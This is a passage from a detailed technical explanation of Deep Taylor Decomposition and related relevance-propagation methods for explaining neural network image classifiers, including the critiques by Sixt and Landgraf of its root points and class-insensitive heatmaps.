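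The earlier rules then apply with v_ij in place of w_ij. Each y_j receives relevance equal to its activation, and the w²-, z⁺- or z^B-rule redistributes this relevance to the neurons i. a_j depends on R_l, which depends on the neurons i through the forward pass, but Montavon and colleagues consider this dependence weak, and the derivation treats a_j as fixed during the root search.

The resulting heatmap is conservative only as far as R̂_k matches R_k. It is also not unique, because the training problem is not convex and a second run could end with different weights. The larger obstacle is the extra training. A big classifier may already have taken weeks or months to train, and this method would also require training a relevance model for every neuron to be explained.

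### A model that needs no training

The training-free relevance model uses the classifier's own weights. To cover several kinds of pooling, it represents the pooled activation as an L_q-norm, x_k = (Σ_j x_j^q)^(1/q). This is the sum of the activations when q = 1 and approaches their maximum as q grows.

The derivation starts one layer up, where the z⁺-rule has given neuron k the relevance

R_k = Σ_l [x_k·w_kl⁺ / Σ_k′ x_k′·w_k′l⁺]·R_l

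Every term contains x_k, so it can come out of the sum:

R_k = x_k·d_k, with d_k = Σ_l w_kl⁺·R_l / Σ_k′ x_k′·w_k′l⁺

The factor d_k is the top-down term. It is large if neuron k has strong positive connections to relevant neurons above. The pooled activation x_k is also a multiple of the plain sum of the activations in its pool, x_k = (Σ_j x_j)·c_k, where c_k is the pooling ratio x_k / Σ_j x_j. Putting the two together gives

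R_k = (Σ_j x_j)·c_k·d_k

Everything up to this point is exact. The approximation is to hold c_k and d_k at their current values as the activations move to a root point, although both factors depend on those activations.

With c_k and d_k constant, R_k is a sum of activations times a fixed number, just like the output of the one-layer network. The only admissible root again has every x_j equal to zero, and the derivative with respect to each x_j is c_k·d_k. Detection neuron j therefore receives

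R_j = c_k·d_k·x_j = [x_j / Σ_j′ x_j′]·R_k

Since x_j is max(0, Σ_i x_i·w_ij + b_j), the relevance R_j is the output of a ReLU neuron multiplied by c_k·d_k. Multiplying a function by a positive constant does not move its roots, so the search directions from the one-layer network lead to the same roots, and R_j divides among the neurons i in the same proportions as before.

This argument also explains why every layer except the first has to use the z⁺-rule. The argument requires x_k to be a factor of R_k. Under the w²-rule, neuron k's share of the relevance depends only on weights, so a neuron that outputs zero could receive relevance, and no model of the form "activation times constant" can represent that. The z^B-rule has the same problem because of its upper limit h_i, which ReLU activations do not have. The z-rule does contain x_k, but it can make d_k negative, and the heatmap would no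 longer be positive. With the z⁺-rule, the neurons i again receive relevance equal to their activation times some factor, so the argument repeats layer by layer down to the pixels. No relevance model is needed below them, so the first layer can use whichever rule suits the input domain.

### How constant are the constants?

For sum-pooling, c_k is always 1. For max-pooling, it can change. A pool with activations 3 and 1 has c_k = 3/4, which stays the same if both activations halve or swap places. If only the larger one falls, from 3 to 1, c_k drops to 1/2. Montavon and colleagues argue that in a large pool, independent changes in the activations are much like swaps, which don't change c_k.

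They note that the pool affects d_k most directly through x_k, which is one of many terms in the denominator, so the pool's influence on d_k should be small.

A small example shows the kind of error that can occur. Suppose two pooling neurons with activations 3 and 1 feed a single output neuron through weights of 1, and the output neuron has a bias of −1. The output is 3, and the first pooling neuron receives three quarters of it, 2.25, so d₁ = 2.25/3 = 0.75. If that neuron's activation falls to 1.5, the output falls to 1.5 and the neuron's relevance to 0.9, so d₁ should be 0.6. The relevance model still uses 0.75 and predicts a relevance of 1.125. At an activation of 0.5, the model predicts 0.375, but the correct relevance is 0.17. Without the bias, d₁ would always be 1 and the model would be exact.

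The argument that x_k is only one term among many is weaker for the step from j to i. The search for one detection neuron's root changes the activations x_i, which other detection neurons also take as inputs, so many terms in the denominator of d_k change together. Montavon and colleagues give reasons to expect small errors but do not bound them, so tests on actual networks are needed to show whether the approximation is good enough.

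### The digit network with a second layer

Montavon and colleagues first tried the relevance models on the same digit task as before, with a deeper network. Its first layer had 400 detection neurons, summed in groups of four into 100 pooling neurons. These fed another 400 detection neurons, whose sum was the output. They trained the min-max model alongside the network. DTD used the z⁺-rule in the upper layer and the z^B-rule in the lower one.

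Sensitivity analysis again gave uneven heatmaps, with relevance on the empty border and on the distractor digit. The Taylor expansion at the nearest root ignored the background but also put relevance on the distractor, and the relevances again added up to less than the output. Both versions of DTD gave more complete heatmaps with less relevance on the distractor, much like those from the one-layer network. Their relevances were never negative, and the sums matched the output closely for the min-max model and exactly for the training-free model.

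The exact match is not evidence that c_k and d_k are nearly constant, because the training-free rules divide relevance at each step into fractions that add up to 1. This keeps the total right even if the approximation is poor. The network also used sum-pooling, which makes c_k constant, so the experiment tested only d_k.

The min-max and training-free models produced heatmaps of similar quality, although the min-max model learns how relevance varies with the activations and the training-free model assumes a simple relationship. Montavon and colleagues take this as a sign that the approximations are valid in practice. The result gives some support, but they judged the heatmaps by eye, and both models use the z⁺-rule in the upper layer and the z^B-rule in the lower one, which could also make the heatmaps similar.

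### CaffeNet and GoogleNet

The larger test used two existing image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet, trained on data from the 2012 and 2014 competitions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both are convolutional networks, in which a layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions in the image. At each position this is an ordinary weighted sum, so the propagation rules apply unchanged. Montavon and colleagues applied the z^B-rule to the first convolutional layer and the z⁺-rule to all higher convolutional and fully connected layers. They then summed the relevances of the three colour channels to get one value per pixel.

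They left the networks as they were, which meant departing from the theory in two ways. The first concerns biases. Nobody had constrained them during training, and some were positive. Montavon and colleagues treated a positive bias as an additional neuron that can receive relevance, which changes the z⁺-rule to

R_i = Σ_j [z_ij⁺ / (Σ_i′ z_i′j⁺ + max(0, b_j))]·R_j

The neuron from the previous section, with weights (1, −1, 0.5), input (2, 1, 1) and a bias of 2, outputs 3.5. The positive contributions are 2 and 0.5 from the inputs and 2 from the bias. Dividing the 3.5 in proportion to these gives the inputs 1.56, 0 and 0.39, and the bias 1.56. The bias's share, 44% of the neuron's relevance, does not reach the layer below. The change gives the neuron a root again, because the search can now lower the bias together with the inputs. But no image can change a bias, so the root does not correspond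 to any input the network could receive.

With this modification, the pixel relevances may no longer add up to the output. Montavon and colleagues proved consistency for the one-layer network and list it as a property of the training-free method, but here it holds only if the relevance assigned to the biases is included in the total.

The other departure was to skip the normalization layers, which rescale activations, when propagating relevance. The heatmaps therefore describe a slightly different computation from the one that produced the class score.

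Searching for a nearest root took too much computation for these networks. Sensitivity analysis was the only method outside the LRP family in the comparison. The images came from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons. The 2015 version by Montavon and colleagues shows heatmaps for eight of them, plus a close-up of a volcano, and the 2017 version keeps four of the eight and the volcano close-up.

On most of these images, DTD highlighted parts that a person would pick out, such as a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head, the flame above some matches, and the wheels of a motorcycle. It marked both frogs in a picture of two, whereas sensitivity analysis favoured one. It mostly ignored the horizontal lines above the cat and the grass behind the motorcycle. It did worse on overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour and on a scooter in a busy street, where it assigned a lot of relevance to the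 background.

The heatmaps for the two networks were similar, but GoogleNet's were better resolved. Montavon and colleagues see the similarity as a sign that the method does not depend much on architecture. They connect the finer detail to GoogleNet's higher accuracy and suggest that CaffeNet relies more on context. Both readings are plausible, but similar heatmaps support the method only if the two networks use similar features, and the researchers did not check this independently.

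Some of the detail came from the network's architecture. In the close-up of the volcano, relevance lay on both sides of the mountain's outline, which makes sense because a filter needs both sides to detect an edge. The close-up also showed a regular pattern unrelated to the volcano. Its spacing matched the first layer's stride, the number of pixels between neighbouring filter positions, which is 4 in CaffeNet and 2 in GoogleNet.

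Montavon and colleagues evaluate the ImageNet heatmaps only by looking at selected images. They do not count how often the heatmaps were right or test how changing the highlighted pixels affects the class score. For quantitative results, they refer to a separate study of sensitivity analysis and of propagation methods similar to DTD.

### The comparison with LRP

In the comparison described earlier, which included CaffeNet and GoogleNet, DTD was more stable across networks, while LRP was sharper and put less relevance on irrelevant areas. The supplement to the 2015 version shows that LRP depended on tuning. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet but gave heatmaps that were too sparse on GoogleNet. LRP heatmaps also had less of the stride pattern than DTD heatmaps.

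Judging by the formulas, the difference in sharpness may come from how the methods treat negative contributions. This is the main difference between them, since DTD amounts to the αβ-rule with β = 0 above the first layer. With β = 1, a neuron in the background can receive positive relevance from one neuron above and negative relevance from another, and the two can cancel. Because DTD's z⁺-rule never assigns negative relevance, small positive amounts add up instead, which may explain the blur.

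### Activation times a constant

Later work states the relevance model more simply. In their review, Samek and colleagues write the relevance of a neuron as

R̂_j = x_j·c_j

and treat c_j as constant. Here c_j covers everything above neuron j. For a detection neuron in the earlier derivation, it is the product c_k·d_k. Pooling no longer needs a place in the formula, because it becomes a separate layer with its own rule.

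The chapter by Samek and colleagues justifies the formula by working down from the output, where relevance equals the class score (the value before the network converts its scores into probabilities), so the constant is exactly 1. If the formula holds in one layer, a suitable propagation rule gives each neuron in the layer below a relevance equal to its activation times a sum over many neurons. Each term of that sum contains another sum over many activations, so the factor multiplying the neuron's activation should vary little when a few activations change. This argument generalizes the original one for d_k, and it also gives no bound on the error or on how errors build up over many layers.

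Samek and colleagues show that if a rectified network has no biases and every layer uses the z-rule, the factor c_j is the derivative of the output with respect to x_j. It is therefore exactly constant within a linear region, a connected set of inputs over which the network has a single gradient. But the resulting heatmap is gradient × input, with the noise that DTD was supposed to avoid. The z⁺-rule reduces this noise by giving up the exact correspondence with the gradient.

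The simpler model also fits more rules into the framework. One is the γ-rule, which counts positive weights more heavily than negative ones:

R_i = Σ_j [x_i·(w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺) / Σ_i′ x_i′·(w_i′j + γ·w_i′j⁺)]·R_j

Ignoring biases, the search direction is x_i for inputs with negative weights and (1 + γ)·x_i for those with positive weights. Setting γ = 0 gives the z-rule, and increasing γ brings the result closer to the z⁺-rule. The larger γ is, the more the search concentrates on lowering the inputs that excite the neuron.

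The ε-rule corresponds to a Taylor expansion at a reference point between the input and the root. For a neuron without a bias, this point is the input scaled by ε/(x_j + ε). The same fraction of the relevance stays in the constant term and is absorbed by ε, so weakly activated neurons lose the largest share.

The αβ-rule can be derived from DTD only when α = 1 and β = 0. The setting α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, but it still has no such derivation.

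Practice has also moved away from the original rules for pooling and normalization. The training-free model divides relevance within a pool in proportion to the activations, so a max-pooling neuron with inputs 3 and 1 and relevance 3 would pass down 2.25 and 0.75. In their chapter, Samek and colleagues recommend giving all 3 to the larger input, since it determined the maximum. Average pooling needs no special rule because it is a linear layer with positive weights.

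After training, a batch normalization layer only multiplies each value by a fixed number and adds another, so one can merge it into the neighbouring linear layer before computing the heatmap. Unlike skipping the layer, merging leaves the network's function unchanged, but it can produce new positive biases.

### Cost and software

DTD needs one forward pass to compute the activations and one backward pass to distribute the relevance. Montavon and colleagues show in their supplement that each rule takes only a few matrix operations. For the z⁺-rule, one multiplies the activations by the positive weights to get the denominators, divides the upper layer's relevances by them, multiplies the result by the transpose of the same weights, and then multiplies by the activations.

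Samek and colleagues timed LRP, which has the same structure, on a graphics processor. The table gives explanations per second for two image classifiers. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and measures the change in the output. Their version of integrated gradients used 25 evaluations per image.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.8 | 8.7 |
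| LRP | 204.1 | 188.7 |

An LRP explanation took only about three times as long as a single forward pass, but the software needs access to every layer and a suitable rule for each.

*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) introduced Zennit, a PyTorch package that supplies such rules. Zennit changes how PyTorch computes gradients in each layer, so that an ordinary gradient computation returns relevances. The user chooses a "composite", which assigns rules to layers by their type and position. One built-in composite uses the z^B-rule for the first convolutional layer, the γ-rule for the other convolutional layers and the ε-rule for fully connected layers, and takes the lowest and highest possible pixel values as parameters. This is an example of the later practice of mixing rules by layer. Zennit can also merge batch normalization layers temporarily and split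 up modules that have no rule of their own, as in ResNets.

Anders and colleagues list several alternative software packages. The LRP Toolbox supports the Caffe framework, Matlab and Python. iNNvestigate works with Keras models but makes custom rules harder to add. Captum offers many attribution methods for PyTorch, but at the time it lacked the layer-specific rules that LRP needs.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduced a newer implementation, DynamicLRP, which works on the individual operations that software like PyTorch records for computing gradients, rather than on whole layers. If an activation needed to divide an operation's relevance is missing, DynamicLRP passes a placeholder down the graph and completes the division after recovering the activation further along.

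## Small random networks: are the expansions valid?

The rules for deep networks treat the factor c_j as constant while the activations move to a root. Applying the rules does not require computing the roots, so a user of DTD does not see where they lie or whether c_j stays constant on the way there. Sixt and Landgraf calculated the roots for a small network and studied the layer-by-layer Taylor expansion without treating c_j as constant. They conclude that many of the roots are invalid and that the theory leaves the choice of root so open that it can justify any heatmap.

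### Linear regions

Every neuron in a rectified network has a hinge, the set of inputs at which it switches on or off. The linear region of an input x contains every point reachable from x without a change in gradient.

Taylor's theorem requires the gradient to change continuously between the input x and the reference point x̃, and a hinge breaks this condition. If x̃ lies in the same linear region as x, a first-order expansion is exact. If x̃ lies beyond a hinge, the gradient there may be very different from the gradient at x. The expansion could still give the right total by chance, but nothing bounds its error.

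The one-input network from earlier, max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 3), shows the effect of this. At x = 4 it outputs 4, its slope is 2, and its region is everything above 3. An expansion at 3.5 is exact, since 3 + 2·0.5 = 4, but it attributes only 1 to the input and leaves 3 in the constant term. The network's root, at x = 1, is outside the region. At the region's edge, x = 3, the network still outputs 2, so a valid expansion can attribute at most half of the output.

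In a deep network the regions can be tiny. Sixt and Landgraf suggest that this is the more general problem behind the noisy gradients and near-identical roots that motivated DTD.

By the same reasoning, they object to using the origin as a root. When the biases are strictly negative, the gradient at the origin is zero, so expanding there gives every input zero relevance, however large the output is.

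The objection is correct, but it barely affects the propagation rules. DTD expands each neuron where the search line crosses its plane, not at the origin, and uses the gradient from the active side. The objection also doesn't apply to networks without biases. In these networks, shrinking the input shrinks every activation by the same factor and switches no neuron off, so the gradient stays the same all the way down to the origin. An expansion at the origin is then exact for every input and gives the same relevances as gradient × input.

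### Smaller expansions, same regions

Sixt and Landgraf's first proposition is that replacing one large expansion with many small ones does not enlarge the region where a root is valid.

The proof works down from the output by induction. In the top layer, relevance is the output, so both have the same regions. One layer further down, the relevance passes through another set of ReLUs, which can add hinges but not remove them. A shorter argument also works if the decomposition is conservative. The relevances in a layer then add up to the output, so the output is linear wherever all of them are linear.

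This argument is about all the relevances in a layer together, whereas DTD looks for a separate root for each neuron. Neuron j's expansion only requires R_j to be linear between the input and the root. In the one-input network, DTD expands the first hidden neuron at x = 1, which is outside the network's region, but the expansion is exact because the hinge in between, at x = 3, belongs to the other neuron. Sixt and Landgraf accept such roots for the one-layer network, where they allow any point on the neuron's active side.

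So the proposition rules out a shared root outside the network's region, but it does not show that separate expansions have no advantage. In this example, separate expansions attribute the full output of 4, twice as much as any valid expansion of the whole function.

The expansions are harder to justify in deeper networks, because R_j also depends on the layers above. Sixt and Landgraf point out that c_j cannot be constant over all inputs, but that treating it as constant could be correct within a linear region. With the z⁺-rule, c_j can vary even within such a region. In the earlier example of two pooling neurons with activations 3 and 1 and an output bias of −1, let x be the activation of the first neuron and keep the other at 1. The output is then x, but the first neuron's relevance is x²/(x + 1), which is not linear. This curve is flat at its root, x = 0, so an exact first-order expansion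 there would pass down none of the neuron's relevance at x = 3, which is 2.25. DTD passes down all of it, because the relevance model replaces the curve with a straight line.

### Roots that stay put

Suppose that the root in each layer does not move when the layer's input changes slightly. This is a natural choice, since one could search for a single root in each linear region and use it for every input in that region. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the input relevances are then

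R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the network at the actual input and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. If x̃ is the origin and has no relevance of its own, this is gradient × input. Shrikumar and colleagues had already shown the equivalence for the z-rule, and the proposition extends it to any locally constant roots.

The proof uses the product rule. A neuron's relevance is a sum of terms, each a gradient multiplied by the difference between the neuron's activation and its value at the root. Expanding this relevance in the layer below requires differentiating it. The gradient and the root are both constant within a region, so the derivative of the gradient is zero and the derivative of the difference is 1. This leaves only the gradient of the layer above. Repeating the step in every layer multiplies these gradients together, and by the chain rule their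 product is the gradient of the whole network.

Only the root in the input layer affects the result; the roots in the hidden layers do not. Decomposing the network one layer at a time leads back to the gradient that DTD was designed to improve on. A continuity requirement does not rule this case out, because the roots may jump at the boundary between two regions.

### Roots that move with the input

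If the root moves when the input changes, the derivative of the difference between them is 1 minus the derivative of the root, instead of 1. The extra term changes the relevances in the layer below. DTD restricts where a root may lie but not how quickly it moves. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that choosing a suitable derivative for the root can produce any explanation.

For example, suppose a small network passes two non-negative inputs unchanged through the hidden neurons h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and outputs max(0, 2h₁ − h₂ − 1). For the input (3, 2), the output is 3. Expanding it at the hidden root (1.5, 2) gives h₁ a relevance of 2·(3 − 1.5) = 3 and h₂ a relevance of 0. Only h₁ has relevance to pass down to the inputs, and how that relevance varies with the inputs depends on whether and how the root moves when they change.

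- If the root is fixed, the relevance of h₁ is 2·(x₁ − 1.5). It depends only on x₁, so the input relevances are (3, 0).
- If the root is (1.5 + s, 2 + 2s), with s = (x₁ − 3) − 1.5·(x₂ − 2), the relevance of h₁ simplifies to 3·(x₂ − 1). It depends only on x₂. Expanding it at x₂ = 1 gives the input relevances (0, 3).

At the actual input, s is zero, so the hidden root is (1.5, 2) in both cases. The moving root always satisfies 2h₁ − h₂ = 1, so it remains a root as it moves. Every reference point lies in the input's linear region or on its edge. Both heatmaps are non-negative and sum to 3, but one assigns the entire output to x₁ and the other assigns it to x₂, which has a negative weight.

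Requiring a valid root and a consistent heatmap does not rule out this moving root, though nobody would choose it in practice.

### Smooth activations

One could remove the hinges by replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, log(1 + e^z), which rounds off the ReLU's corner. The gradient is then continuous everywhere, so Taylor's theorem applies at any reference point.

The fourth proposition describes the cost. Each relevance now contains a derivative that varies with the activations, and expanding it in the layer below means differentiating it again. With n layers, this leads to derivatives of order n. Sixt and Landgraf say that it is unclear how such chains behave. (The product rule shows one exception: if the root is constant, so is the derivative evaluated there, and the higher orders do not appear.)

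Even a single softplus neuron has no root to expand around, because softplus never reaches zero. Expanding around a point where the output is small gives a small first-order term, because the slope there is small too. For example, softplus is about 3.05 at z = 3, but an expansion around z = −5, where the output is below 0.01, has a first-order term of only 0.05 and leaves nearly all of the output in the remainder.

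Montavon and colleagues mention a shifted version that does have a root, log(0.5 + 0.5·e^(tz))/t, which approaches the ReLU as t grows. They use it to argue that a whole-network Taylor expansion can be positive. But its slope at the root is always 1/2, so as t grows, an expansion there recovers only half of a positive output. With a ReLU, the convention of taking the gradient from the active side of the hinge avoids this loss, but a smooth function has only one gradient at the root.

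### The root-point experiment

Sixt and Landgraf then tested whether the roots of the practical rules lie in the same linear region as the input. Their network had ten inputs and three layers of ten neurons, each with a ReLU. The weights were random and the biases were zero or negative, as the original paper recommends. They drew 1,000 random inputs that gave an output above 0.1, computed the root points, and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input.

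Two points in the same region must have equal gradients, but equal gradients are not enough, because a path on which the gradient never changes must also connect them. The test did not check for such a path, so the results may overstate how many roots were valid by its standard.

With the γ-rule at γ = 1, the gradients matched in 38.70% of cases, but the first proposition requires them to match in every case. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was the same at the root as at the input, although one would expect a root to change it. The gradients also failed to match in some cases with the z-rule, w²-rule and z⁺-rule. For the z-rule, the test used the origin as the root, where strictly negative biases guarantee a mismatch.

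The unchanged outputs may have a harmless cause. In the pseudocode, the distance from the input to the root is proportional to the neuron's relevance, so a neuron with no relevance gets the input itself as its root. Such a neuron propagates no relevance and cannot distort the heatmap, but it automatically passes the gradient test. If this explains all the unchanged outputs (13.85%), only about 29% of the remaining roots had matching gradients.

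The pseudocode also raises a doubt about the main result. It calculates the distance as

t = R_j / Σ_i v_i·w_ij

But to reach the point where neuron j outputs zero, the numerator has to be the neuron's activation x_j, as it is in Sixt and Landgraf's derivation of the root for deep networks. Using the relevance instead gives the same point in a one-layer network, where relevance equals activation, but generally not in a deeper one. For a neuron with an activation of 2, the pseudocode stops where the weighted sum plus bias is 1.5 if the relevance is 0.5, and −3 if the relevance is 5, so neither point is a root of the neuron.

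The derivation and the pseudocode give the same heatmap. The derivation applies the constant factor c_j to the gradient and the pseudocode applies it to the step, so the product of gradient and step is the same. Sixt and Landgraf checked their implementation against Captum and found differences below 10⁻⁸, but they compared only the relevances. If the code follows the pseudocode, many of the points in the experiment were not the ones DTD prescribes.

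The same substitution affects their complaint in a footnote that the γ-rule can give negative activations at the root, which a ReLU could never produce. This can happen if the step depends on relevance. If the numerator contains the activation instead and the bias is zero or less, the γ-rule's roots are never negative for non-negative inputs.

The criterion is also stricter than DTD needs, because it uses the gradient of the whole network. It would reject the root at x = 1 in the one-input example, where the slope is 1 instead of 2, even though that expansion is exact. A better test would use the correct root and measure how much the neuron's own relevance differs from the relevance model's prediction along the path to that root.

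Such a test would probably still find errors. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, a short paper on the method, presents the z⁺-rule as suitable for any ReLU neuron with positive inputs and a negative bias. These conditions apply to each neuron separately, so they don't prevent neurons in higher layers from switching on or off during the search, which would change c_j. The experiment supports this concern, but 38.70% is not a reliable estimate of how often DTD goes wrong.

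It is also uncertain how the result carries over to trained networks. Sixt and Landgraf did not train theirs, reasoning that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is sound, but it does not show how common invalid roots are in practice. They expect more complex networks to be worse because the number of regions increases exponentially with depth. Training may have the opposite effect. Patel and Montufar, in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that networks which learn low-dimensional features have fewer regions per unit of volume around the data. A trained network could therefore have larger regions near the data, although a DTD root can lie far from it.

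### Is there a principle for choosing the root?

The claim that DTD can justify any explanation does not apply once a particular rule is chosen. Using the z⁺-rule in every layer fixes the search direction and how each root moves with the input, which leaves only one possible heatmap. The question is whether the theory gives a reason to choose that rule over another.

Montavon and colleagues call the root the "one free variable" of a Taylor decomposition, but their preference for the nearest root limits which root can be used. Once we choose how to measure distance, a neuron's nearest root is unique and its derivative is determined. This preference would have excluded the moving root above, because the nearest root to (3, 2) is (1.8, 2.6). But, as we saw, the method drops this criterion when the inputs are restricted.

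The training-free relevance model also requires the z⁺-rule above the first layer. This requirement comes from the approximation, not from Taylor's theorem, and the later relevance model does not have it.

As more rules became available, the reasons for choosing between them became less formal. A 2019 overview of LRP by the same research group recommends different rules for different layers because activations in some layers are more entangled or their gradients contain more spurious variation. It also recommends asking the user what kind of explanation is easiest to understand. Sixt and Landgraf object that this leaves the choice to the user. They contrast DTD with Shapley values, which are the only attributions that satisfy a set of four axioms, whereas no comparable result identifies a unique set of roots for DTD.

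This weakens the argument, which Sixt and Landgraf quote from Holzinger and colleagues (2022), that LRP's theoretical underpinning makes it trustworthy. A derivation cannot make a heatmap trustworthy if it could equally produce one that credits the opposite input. It can still help generate rules and compare their assumptions, but each rule then needs support from tests.

Some later work treats the choice as an empirical problem. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) searches over the settings of attribution methods and calls the question of which are best "barely researched". *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) optimizes the DTD root itself. Any such search needs a score for the quality of a heatmap, so the result depends on how well the score measures that quality. Sixt and Landgraf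 see no way to repair the theory and recommend methods with a simpler rationale, such as finding which parts of the input can be deleted without changing the output.

### Learning the root from data

PatternAttribution, a DTD variant by Kindermans and colleagues, had already tried to base the choice of root point on evidence. Its root is the distractor, the part of a neuron's input that the weights cancel out, so the search direction is the direction of the signal.

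To find the signal, the method looks at how the inputs vary with the neuron's output y across the data. For a linear neuron without a bias, if the distractor is uncorrelated with y, any correlation between an input and y must come from the signal. The signal direction is therefore

a_i = cov(x_i, y) / var(y)

where cov is the covariance and var the variance. The root is x̃_i = x_i − a_i·y, and input i receives the relevance a_i·w_i·y. This is the general DTD rule with a as the search direction.

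We can apply this to the earlier neuron with weights (1, −1), whose input (3, 2) could arise from two combinations of signal and distractor. If the signal affects only x₁, x₂ is uncorrelated with the output and the direction is (1, 0). The root is (2, 2) and the relevances are (1, 0). If the signal lowers x₂ instead, the direction is (0, −1), the root is (3, 3), and the relevances are (0, 1). PatternAttribution is right in both cases, unlike the z⁺-rule.

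The result depends on the assumption about the distractor. Suppose the signal affects only x₁, but the distractor tends to be larger when the signal is larger, and their covariance is half the signal's variance. The estimated direction becomes (1.5, 0.5), and the relevances for an output of 1 are 1.5 and −0.5. The second input has negative relevance although it still carries no signal. The direction is also estimated from data, so the same network can get different heatmaps if those data change.

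PatternAttribution gives a reason, which DTD lacked, for preferring one search direction. It does not solve the problem with linear regions, because the learned root still belongs to a single neuron and the higher layers can still change linear region on the way to it. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that PatternAttribution's heatmaps, like DTD's, did not depend on the parameters in the network's later layers, which is the fault that led to the theoretical analysis.

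## Image and question-answering networks: does the heatmap depend on the output?

An image classifier computes a score for every class, and DTD can explain any of them. With the z⁺-rule, the heatmaps for different classes look almost the same, though they should differ if each one shows why its class received its score. Sixt and colleagues explained VGG-16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image and scaled both heatmaps to between 0 and 1. The L1 norm of the difference between the heatmaps (the sum of the absolute differences) was 0.000371.

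### Changing the class, the parameters and the relevance

Sixt and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and on a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. They used 200 validation images. Most of the methods they tested modify the backward pass that computes a gradient, as DTD does. These included several settings of LRP, guided backpropagation, PatternAttribution and Excitation Backpropagation, which amounts to using the z⁺-rule in every layer. They also tested DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value for a reference input and passes the differences back through the network.

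The first test compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. For DTD and most of the other modified methods, the SSIM was very close to 1. For the rest, it was between 0.4 and 0.8.

They then ran a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. It replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and checks whether the heatmap changes. The methods split into the same two groups on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In the insensitive group, the SSIM stayed close to 1 even after some of the convolutional layers had random parameters.

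With DTD, randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole heatmap. One would expect this if the class score turned negative, because the z⁺-rule multiplies the starting relevance only by non-negative fractions. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared each original heatmap with both the new one and its sign-reversed version, and kept the higher similarity.

Their last test kept the network unchanged and randomized the relevance. They put two random lists of relevances into the final layer, passed both back through the network, and measured the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 if two lists are proportional to each other. With five random lists per image, this gave 1,000 paths through each network. Every modified method except DeepLIFT and the z-rule reached at least 0.99, although LRP with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. In the six-layer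 network, the median for the z⁺-rule was above 0.999999. So for most of the modified methods, it made almost no difference in these networks where relevance started.

### Why the starting point stops mattering

The z⁺-rule passes fractions of each neuron's relevance to the neurons in the layer below. The fractions for a whole layer form a matrix, where each column lists the fractions passed down from one upper neuron. No entry is negative, and every column adds up to 1 if the biases receive no relevance.

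If a layer has two upper and two lower neurons and its matrix has the columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), the two upper neurons distribute their relevance quite differently from each other. The table shows what happens to one unit of relevance as it passes through several layers that each have this matrix.

| Layers | Starting at the first neuron | Starting at the second neuron | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
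| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.300 |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.090 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) | 0.002 |

After five layers, the heatmap has practically the same pattern wherever the relevance started, though the total can differ. Starting with 10 units at the first neuron gives (5.72, 4.28), while starting with 2 units at the second gives (1.14, 0.86). Heatmap software usually removes this difference by normalizing the values before drawing them. Dividing each pair by its larger value gives about (1, 0.75) in both cases.

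The convergence also occurs when layers have different matrices, as they do in real networks. For two-neuron layers with columns (a, 1 − a) and (b, 1 − b), each layer multiplies the difference by its own a − b. Five layers with a − b values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 multiply the difference by about 0.007 in total. If no entry is negative, the absolute value of a − b is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if each upper neuron sends all its relevance to a different lower neuron.

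Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. A matrix has rank 1 if all its columns are multiples of a single column, so it turns every starting list into the same pattern. They show that if an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a limit, the product converges to a rank-1 matrix unless the limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles to each other.

The proof tracks the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Adding a layer at the output end replaces the columns with non-negative mixtures of the old ones. These mixtures lie inside the cone the old columns span, so the widest angle can't grow. If it stopped shrinking before reaching zero, the limit would have to be one of the excluded matrices.

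The theorem applies to infinitely many layers, so the evidence for how much convergence occurs in sixteen comes from the cosine test and a simulation using random matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16. In the simulation, all-positive matrices converged to within rounding error after seven multiplications. The simulation treated each convolution filter as covering only one position. Actual convolutions mix relevance between neighbouring positions, so a pattern converges first at each position and then, more slowly, across the image.

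The heatmap still depends on the image, because the fractions contain the activations x_i. It also depends on the weights in the early layers. But it loses the information that enters at the top of the network, including the choice of class.

This is awkward for DTD because it is designed to produce positive relevances. The z⁺-rule guarantees them by making every matrix non-negative, which also causes the convergence. The z^B-rule and the w²-rule don't help when used in the first layer, since their fractions are non-negative too.

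Negative fractions can preserve the differences, but a few are not enough. LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 still converged in the experiments, and even α = 5 and β = 4 converged considerably on ResNet-50. DeepLIFT avoided the problem because its positive and negative relevances can influence each other on the way back to the input. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT also converged, as their analysis had predicted, which is good evidence that they identified the right cause.

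### Finding the right object

The insensitivity is easy to miss when each photograph contains one kind of object, as in ImageNet, because a heatmap of everything the network responds to will mostly cover that object. Sixt and colleagues give this as one reason few people had noticed the problem. Another is that nobody knows the correct heatmap for a photograph, so people may blame the network when an explanation looks odd.

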